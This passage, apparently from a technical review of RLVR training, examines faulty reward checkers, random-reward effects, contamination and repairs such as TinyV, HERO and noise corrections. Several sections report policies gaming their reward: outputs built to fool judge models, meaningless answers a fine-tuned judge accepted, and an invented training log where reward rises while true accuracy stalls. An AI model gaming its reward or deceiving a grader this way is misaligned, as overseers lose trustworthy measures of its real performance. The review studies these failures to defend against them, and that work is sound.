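Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in that they are long sums with many decimal places. The policy almost never gets these exactly right, so the "correct" reward had to give partial credit for close answers. Random rewards might fail on such sums even if they help with other unfamiliar problems.

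Wu and colleagues also traced part of the gain to the prompt format. Qwen's official chat template lowers the base model's accuracy, and much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without the template. A blog post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. If that figure means percentage points, the prompt alone raised the score almost as much as training on random rewards did.

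### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. Without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs improved from 65.6% to 76.6% accuracy on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but training then became unstable and performance dropped. With clipping, it improved without the crash. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained less. On harder AIME problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B drifted without much improvement, while the Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved steadily at first.

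These results show that the effect isn't confined to Qwen-Math, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report that both the original Llama model and the teacher of the version they trained show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

Their theory also has a gap. If n of a group's G rollouts are correct, random rewards reduce the total advantage of the correct rollouts by an expected n(G − n)/G, before division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight rollouts are correct and 3 when twelve are, but also 3 when only four are. In every case the loss equals the whole advantage that correct rewards would have given, so the formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

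### Narrow and broad prompts

In August 2026, Clay and colleagues reported training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The model improved on two mathematics benchmarks when it trained on 100 mathematics problems. When it trained on 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, it hardly improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other.

Random rewards made OLMo 3 worse with both broad and narrow sets of prompts. With 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, code and instruction-following, the scores of the version that had learned from example answers collapsed on every benchmark at around step 400. With 100 mathematics problems, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues conclude that random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow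 and the model already has a strong tendency to answer correctly in that subject.

The runs don't isolate the effect of breadth, because the narrow sets were also a hundred times smaller and the model saw each problem far more often. Clay and colleagues suggest that likely answers get more random rewards because the model produces them more often, but they also get more random penalties for the same reason. The OLMo result is also some evidence against the idea that a strong starting model is enough, because its starting score of 86% was already high. However, the training problems may have been harder than GSM8K.

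### What remains disputed

The newest evidence fits none of the three explanations neatly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved versions of OLMo-2 on newly generated school-style arithmetic problems. Random rewards added 4.3 points on average to the version saved at the end of general pretraining. They added 26.8 points, from a start of 13.5%, to a version saved shortly into the next stage, which used more specialised data. Memorised answers can't explain a gain on new problems, although that stage may have made the model familiar with problems of this type.

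The average obscures how much the runs differed. Four of the eight ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four gained little or nothing on average. Across twelve versions from that stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

Mao and colleagues then trained the earlier and later versions on identical rollouts with identical random rewards. With one set of rollouts, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With the other set, they gained 13.7 and 2.9, so the accuracy of the rollouts can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to reason and to put a number on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. One plausible reading is that training made the model better at following the instruction,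 though Mao and colleagues allow that it may only have learned to produce right answers more reliably.

Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The explanations can also all be partly true, because a model can already produce memorised solutions, Python code and a familiar answer format, and training can make each of them more common. The studies do establish that one model's gain on an old benchmark is weak evidence that the reward was good.

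### A training log with invented numbers

In the invented log below, the checker's reward keeps rising while the oracle score stalls. The last two columns give the checker's error rates on the policy's outputs at each point.

| Update | Training reward | Oracle score | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 2% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 4% | 8% |
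| 200 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 10% | 6% |
| 300 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 35% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 70% | 4% |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 90% | 4% |

According to the oracle score, the policy stopped improving at about update 200, but the reward kept rising over the last 300 updates. A stall alone doesn't prove gaming, because a policy can reach its limit, but here the checker is also accepting more and more wrong answers.

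The gap between the two scores can be small even when the checker is already making errors. At update 200 the gap is only 0.01, yet the checker wrongly accepts 4.5% of all outputs and wrongly rejects 3.3%. These errors nearly cancel in the average, so comparing the verdicts one by one is safer.

### What the oracle and the audit can miss

If an oracle relies on the same faulty answer key as the checker, its score will repeat the checker's mistakes. The renaming check for the logic puzzles exposed a gap because it tested something the ordinary checker didn't. A language model used as an oracle can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained against one judge learned to write outputs that also deceived the stronger judge used for the test.

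Measuring the checker's error rates at the start and end of training can show whether it gets worse as the policy changes. In one study Gupta and Joshi cite, which did not involve reinforcement learning, a verifier without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Small samples make this check less reliable. If the policy is right 95% of the time, 200 outputs contain only about ten wrong answers, too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. There is also a 13% chance that a sample of 200 contains no example of an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs.

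### Second measures and human ratings

A second metric should measure something the reward leaves out. Character error rate is a weak check on a model trained with word error rate, because the two metrics overlap. For a model trained to write patches that textually resemble a reference, running tests on the patches is a better check, but only of the behaviour those tests cover.

Measuring accuracy over several attempts can reveal losses that single-attempt accuracy misses. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments that rewarded models for agreeing with their own majority answer. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly learned to solve 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy held steady or rose. Single-attempt accuracy can rise despite such losses if a model becomes more consistent on problems it could already solve.

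Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is a poor guide to whether a gain is real, though some researchers also watch it. In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy rose without clipping and fell with clipping, and accuracy could improve in either case. Clay and colleagues' OLMo model lost most of its GSM8K accuracy while its entropy fell slightly.

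Human ratings can catch problems that no available formula measures, as when listeners disliked the synthetic speech with the lowest error rate. But detecting small differences is expensive because it takes many ratings. If people prefer one system to another 56% of the time, a study needs roughly 540 independent votes comparing the two to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level. People can also miss errors they don't check for, such as a wrong digit in a long table.

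### Baselines, extractors and fresh questions

A random-reward run and a format-only run show how much a model improves without learning from correct answers. Comparing them with the real run gives only a rough estimate of how much the correct reward contributed, because different rewards may improve the same model in different ways. More than one random-reward run is needed, because Mao and colleagues' runs diverged so much. The original model, prompted with a few worked examples, is a baseline that needs no training, and Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat it.

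Scoring the same outputs with a second extractor can show whether the answers improved or only their format changed. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) did this for four 7-billion-parameter models before and after RLVR on mathematics, using multiple-choice questions from other subjects. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 with one that also accepted answers stated in ordinary text, so 82% of the original gain was a change of format. This share was 77% when language models read the answers instead. For a 32-billion-parameter pair, almost none of the gain was format, because the original model already boxed its answers when asked. Lyu chose which extractors to apply to these questions, so the 82% is not an estimate for published results.

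Testing several model families helps rule out gains that depend on the peculiarities of one. Shao and colleagues reran two published training methods that use little or no labelled data. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain in other families. Models from different families are not always independent, though, since Chen and colleagues' Llama model had learned from another company's model.

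Questions newer than the model rule out memorised answers, but new sets are often small. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so the largest gain from a defective reward there, 4.5 points, is little more than one question. Truncating old problems and checking whether the model completes them word for word, as Wu and colleagues did, can reveal memorisation, but this test may miss problems the model memorised in different wording. Exact completions are also weaker evidence when more of the problem is shown. Given 80% of each MATH-500 problem, even Llama completed 17.8% of them exactly, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

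Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol that includes most of these checks. They also ask researchers to name the checker's version and settings, report separately which program graded the final test, give results for both the best and the last checkpoint, show the variation between runs, and publish the individual verdicts. Published verdicts would let others look for errors the original team didn't think to test for.

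## Which repairs have been shown to work?

The easiest response to a faulty checker is to keep it and use more computing power, which would work if random errors only slowed learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by training two small Qwen2.5 models on school word problems, with a checker made to accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. Sampling many more rollouts per question didn't close the accuracy gap with error-free training, so the reward itself has to change.

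### Cleaning strings and checking answer keys

Fixing a checker's text handling takes a few lines of code. In Xin's audit, whitespace and punctuation caused most of the wrong rejections by Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, and handling them correctly would raise its acceptance from 79.9% to about 98.6%. This estimate comes from fixed strings. A policy in training may gain much less, since it can learn on its own to leave out the full stop. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which a model called xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at comparing answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

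The fix should also be narrow, because lenient rules such as deleting units let wrong answers pass. Anyone who loosens a rule should rerun the checker on wrong answers as well as right ones.

Re-verifying the answer key takes more work, because a person or a strong model has to redo each question, but it has better evidence behind it. All five models that Zhu and Kang trained on database questions did better with the corrected versions. The gain would probably be smaller on school mathematics, where wrong keys are rarer. Starting with questions that strong models answer differently from the key saves work, but it misses errors in the key that the models also make.

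For code, the equivalent is repairing the tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that incomplete tests accept the same wrong programs every time, whereas the errors in most experiments are random. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16 sample programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of those false positives. Such repairs make the training reward more accurate, but they could recover little accuracy on held-out problems, because the faulty tests had barely affected it.

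In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the repair tests a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution. An automated loop that ran the candidate repairs fixed nine of eleven exploitable tasks for $3.60.

A designer could instead drop the questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues compared training on 5,000 questions with simple answers to training on 5,000 questions that had produced false negatives, using an ordinary rule-based checker for both. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.18% after training on the simple set and 51.82% after training on the false-negative set. The two sets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that dropping hard-to-check questions makes training less effective.

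### A small model that reviews rejections

Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to correct false negatives. The rule-based checker runs first, and any answer it accepts is marked correct. If it rejects an answer, TinyV takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer as input, and outputs "True" or "False". The researchers trained it on 159,000 labelled examples, half of them right answers that a rule might miss.

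They then trained two Qwen models with and without TinyV, on questions chosen because the rule had rejected correct answers to them. The table shows results on their test of hard-to-check answers separately from the average score on three ordinary mathematics tests.

| Policy | Reward | Hard-to-check answers | Other three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule | 58.64% | 49.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Rule and TinyV | 68.68% | 49.72% |
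| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule | 62.65% | 55.34% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rule and TinyV | 69.08% | 56.94% |

TinyV added 2.6 and 2.8 points over all four tests, mostly on the hard-to-check answers. The 1.6-point gain in the last column equals four more correct answers on one small competition set, because the changes on the other two tests cancel out. The ordinary tests may also understate the benefit, since the rule-based checker marked them and would again have rejected some correct answers.

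Part of the benefit probably came from groups that would otherwise have provided no training signal. Early in a related run on hard questions, the rule found no right answer in about 50% of groups, compared with 35% for stronger language models.

TinyV added 6% to the training time. It can change the checker's 0 to a 1 but never a 1 to a 0, so it can't remove false positives, and it adds one whenever it wrongly overrules the checker. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported. The gains should be smaller on training sets with fewer awkward answers.

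### How policies fooled the second judge

Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement with several judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify in every run, and in all but one run a language model reviewed the answers Math-Verify rejected. The first two result columns show average accuracy on six mathematics tests, and the last shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

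| Judge for rejected answers | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| General reasoning model, 1.5 billion parameters | 57.3% | not tested | not tested |
| General-verifier, trained by others to check answers | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| The team's own fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |

The 2.3-point gain from the general reasoning model took 25.7% more training time, and training longer with the rule alone did not close the gap. The 3.6-point gain on the science questions is only about seven more right answers, because GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions.

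On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised the judge's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But the fine-tuned judge's rewards eventually diverged from GPT-4o's marks, because the policy learned to submit meaningless answers that the judge accepted. On WebInstruct, the policy ended slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

This generative judge wrote out some reasoning before its verdict. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with xVerify, which gives a verdict directly. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks, and accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination reached 21.7%, against 20.4% for the general reasoning model and 15.3% for the rule alone. This is good evidence for judges that give direct verdicts, but it comes from a single run.

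The general reasoning model may have avoided being hacked only because the policy was too weak to find its faults. In tests on fixed answers written to deceive judges, some kinds of answer fooled the reasoning model about a quarter of the time, but none of the main kinds fooled the larger xVerify model more than 1.1% of the time. Another defence, described by Gupta and Joshi, is to fine-tune a judge on inputs known to deceive it. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found inputs that fooled the fine-tuned judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

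Huang and colleagues tested judges without a rule only on a fixed set of answers, not in training. The general reasoning model alone accepted 72% to 78% of right answers, fewer than Math-Verify did, because it overthought easy cases. Tao and colleagues trained policies with language models as the only checkers. On ordinary mathematics tests, their Qwen3-4B model scored 58.1% and 58.6% after training with two different judges, and 58.3% after training with a rule. On tests with hard-to-check answers, it scored 62.5% and 58.4% with the judges, and 57.1% with the rule. Replacing the rule entirely can therefore help with hard-to-check answers, but every verdict then depends on a judge that makes mistakes.

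### HERO: a learned score confined by a rule

HERO, a method from Tao and colleagues, uses a learned reward model to rank answers that the rule scores equally. The rule first sorts a group of answers into accepted and rejected sets. HERO then rescales the learned scores within each set, to between −0.05 and 0.05 for rejected answers and between 0.95 and 1.05 for accepted ones, so a rejected answer can never outrank an accepted one.

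A plain weighted sum does not guarantee that an accepted answer scores higher than a rejected one. Suppose the rule gives 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, with a weight of 0.9, and the learned score has a weight of 0.1. An accepted answer with a learned score of 3 gets 1.2, while a rejected answer with a learned score of 20 gets 2. Tao and colleagues tried three sets of weights, and each did about as well as the rule alone or worse.

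The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary mathematics test sets after training on problems with easily checked answers, and after training on problems where the sampled answer had failed the rule.

| Policy and training problems | Learned score only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easily checked | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, failed the rule | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
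| OctoThinker-8B, easily checked | 38.1% | 37.6% | 40.1% |
| OctoThinker-8B, failed the rule | 35.4% | 34.6% | 41.0% |

HERO did best in every row, and a 72-billion-parameter reward model gave about the same results as the 7-billion-parameter one. The consistent results across two models are encouraging, but they come from one study of mathematics with a checker that rarely accepts wrong answers. HERO would give any wrong answer that the checker accepts close to full reward. A right answer that the checker rejects still scores far below an accepted one, though HERO may rank it above the other rejected answers.

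The narrow range also limits the learned score's influence less than it seems to. Suppose the rule rejects all four answers in a group, and their learned scores are 2, 4, 5 and 6. HERO rescales these to −0.05, 0, 0.025 and 0.05. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.52, −0.17, 0.51 and 1.18, so the top-scoring rejected answer gets strong reinforcement. This helps if that answer is correct but in an unusual form, or contains useful steps. Otherwise the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

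HERO also multiplies each group's rewards by a weight that is higher when the learned scores vary more. Tao and colleagues credit this weighting with gains of 1.2 points on ordinary tests and 3.8 on hard-to-check answers. But GRPO's full formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any factor shared by the whole group. The weighting can explain the gains only if training left out that division.

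### Correcting for a known error rate

If a checker makes random errors at known rates, a program can adjust the reward so that it is right on average. With a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b, the corrected reward is

(observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

For a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and a wrong answer averages 0. Individual rewards are still noisy, and the noise grows as the denominator, Youden's J, gets smaller.

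Under GRPO, however, this correction does nothing if it comes before the usual normalisation, which cancels any constant shift or scaling of the rewards. Gupta and Joshi say the published methods apply their corrections after group normalisation for this reason. But *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) instead corrects the reward first, subtracts the group's mean, and then divides by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had. It also applies the correction to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation and so doesn't cancel the correction.

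Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, call the correction above "backward" and add a "forward" one that needs only the false-negative rate, b. For example, when b = 0.2, accepted answers can be given a weight of 0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. Right answers then average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong answers average less than 0 whenever J is positive, so the designer doesn't need to know the false-positive rate, a. These weights are the original rewards minus 0.8, so subtracting the group's mean afterwards would erase the correction.

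The checker's error rates must be estimated. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of GSM8K's training questions, about 1,494, and tested the checker on right answers and on copies with altered numbers. A policy's own mistakes may differ from these altered copies. Cai and colleagues can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the answers the rule rejects.

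Gupta and Joshi report that, with planted false negatives that depended on format, training with the forward correction scored 31.2 and uncorrected training scored 20.4. With real checkers, the correction added 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues tested their method on learned reward models and gained 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K under Dr. GRPO and 0.1 to 1.5 points on code.

The correction itself may not have produced all of these last gains. Under Dr. GRPO, using one pair of rates for every question multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has the same effect as taking larger steps and weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tuning those two settings might therefore work just as well. The scaling might also explain why one Llama model reached 71.04% with corrected noisy rewards but only 65.69% with perfect ones, a result that El Mansouri and colleagues attribute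 to regularisation.

The other reason is variation between runs. Under GRPO, they also tested a version that corrects the reward but keeps the ordinary division. By their theory it should match uncorrected training, yet with one reward model it scored 72.82%, compared with 76.47% for uncorrected training. They interpret the drop as showing that both parts of the method are necessary, but it looks more like chance. The drop of 3.65 points is larger than the full method's gains under GRPO, which were 2.65 and 2.81 points.

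Neither correction suits errors that follow a pattern, such as those from wrong answer keys, because an overall error rate doesn't identify the affected questions. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong keys even when they gave it the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger. An early estimate of the rate of such errors would soon be out of date.

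### Holding the policy back

Other restraints can be applied without knowing what errors the checker makes. The most common is the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model and so penalises rare exploits heavily. If a policy comes to always do something it originally did with probability q, the KL divergence must be at least ln(1/q), or 13.8 for a one-in-a-million exploit. But the penalty for a common exploit can be about the same as for real learning. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the phrase that ruined training, "reason step by", appeared in 12.8% of outputs before training, so always producing it requires a divergence of only 2.1. Learning to always do the sums correctly, from a starting accuracy of 16.2%, requires 1.8.

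The penalty's effect also depends on its weight, which Tao and colleagues set to 0.001 for one model and 0 for the other. At 0.001, the penalty for even the one-in-a-million exploit is about 0.014, which is trivial against a reward of 1. A much larger weight limits real learning as well as exploits, especially when the checker is noisy. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy with a penalty weight of 1 ends at 68% with a perfect checker, but at about 50% if a is 0.1 and b is 0.2. With a weight of 0.1, accuracy ends above 99.9% in both cases. Huang and colleagues set the weight to 0, so their results don't show whether a penalty would have stopped the hacking.

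Early stopping can prevent a policy's collapse, but only if someone tracks a score other than the reward. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the learned score alone, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and near zero at step 150. Over the same steps, the average reward rose from under 5 to over 40. Stopping at step 50 would have kept a useful model. However, early stopping doesn't recover the accuracy that a better reward would have produced. With Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, even the best checkpoint on Skywork-OR1 scored 55.5%, while the rule alone reached 58.7%.

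### Thresholds and extra penalties

Turning a graded score into 0 or 1 removes the reward for small improvements in a misleading score. Cai and colleagues say that many RLVR systems do this to make hacking harder, but it creates false positives and false negatives. Tao and colleagues tried several thresholds on a learned reward model. Raising the threshold from the lowest to the highest reduced the share of wrong answers accepted by 28 points and the share of right answers accepted by 29. J stayed between 0.44 and 0.51, so moving the threshold mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. This test used fixed outputs. In training, NVIDIA's threshold for patch similarity gained less than half a point.

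Clipping the size of policy updates is a different method with a similar name. El Mansouri and colleagues found that it made training more stable but didn't correct the bias from checker errors. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring this clipping raised the uncorrected result by about six points in a short test, so some of the damage attributed to noise may have come from leaving the clipping out.

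An extra penalty can work very well when it targets the exact behaviour that earns undeserved reward. Penalising unnecessary tool calls stopped the chemistry model from calling every tool. But every added term has its own specification error. The speech rule, for example, also penalises correct transcripts of people who really do repeat themselves. An added term can also become the only source of differences in reward when the main reward is the same for the whole group, as brevity did in the groups where every answer was wrong.

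A designer can find some of these gaps before training by using the complete reward to score a correct output, an empty one and a padded one. Rangapur and colleagues caught the undeserved credit for blank pages this way. Other gaps appear only as the policy changes, so a new penalty needs to be checked against an oracle score, just as the original reward does.

### Matching the repair to the error

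Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The table includes three repairs from earlier experiments: the renaming check for logic puzzles, alternation with a correct checker, and human preferences for speech.

| Repair | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
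| Clean up whitespace and punctuation | Right answers rejected for their form | Clear on fixed outputs; little evidence on the gain in training |
| Re-verify answer keys | Wrong or incomplete references | Strong for database queries, with five models; weaker for mathematics |
| Repair incomplete tests | Wrong programs that pass | One set of short Python problems; little accuracy to recover |
| Have a small model review rejections | Right answers rejected by the rule | Moderate; gains in two studies, but only with Qwen2.5 policies |
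| Use a judge that gives a direct verdict | The same, with less risk of hacking | Tests on fixed outputs and one training run |
| HERO | Groups in which the rule scores every answer the same | Moderate; two models in one study of mathematics |
| Correct for known error rates | Random errors | Mixed; good with planted errors, small gains with real checkers, failure on wrong keys |
| KL penalty | Exploits that are rare in the starting model | Mostly theoretical |
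| Early stopping | Collapse late in training | Apparent only in hindsight, from runs that collapsed |
| Threshold a graded score | Credit for misleading resemblance | Weak; very small gains on code patches |
| Add a penalty term | One known exploit | Strong in a few cases, negligible in others |
| Test a stricter property | Shortcuts that satisfy the original check | One pair of runs on one kind of puzzle |
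| Alternate with a correct checker | False positives the policy can trigger | Good, but only on arithmetic |
| Train on human preferences | Qualities that no formula measures, such as prosody | One Korean voice; a small gain in one of three rounds |
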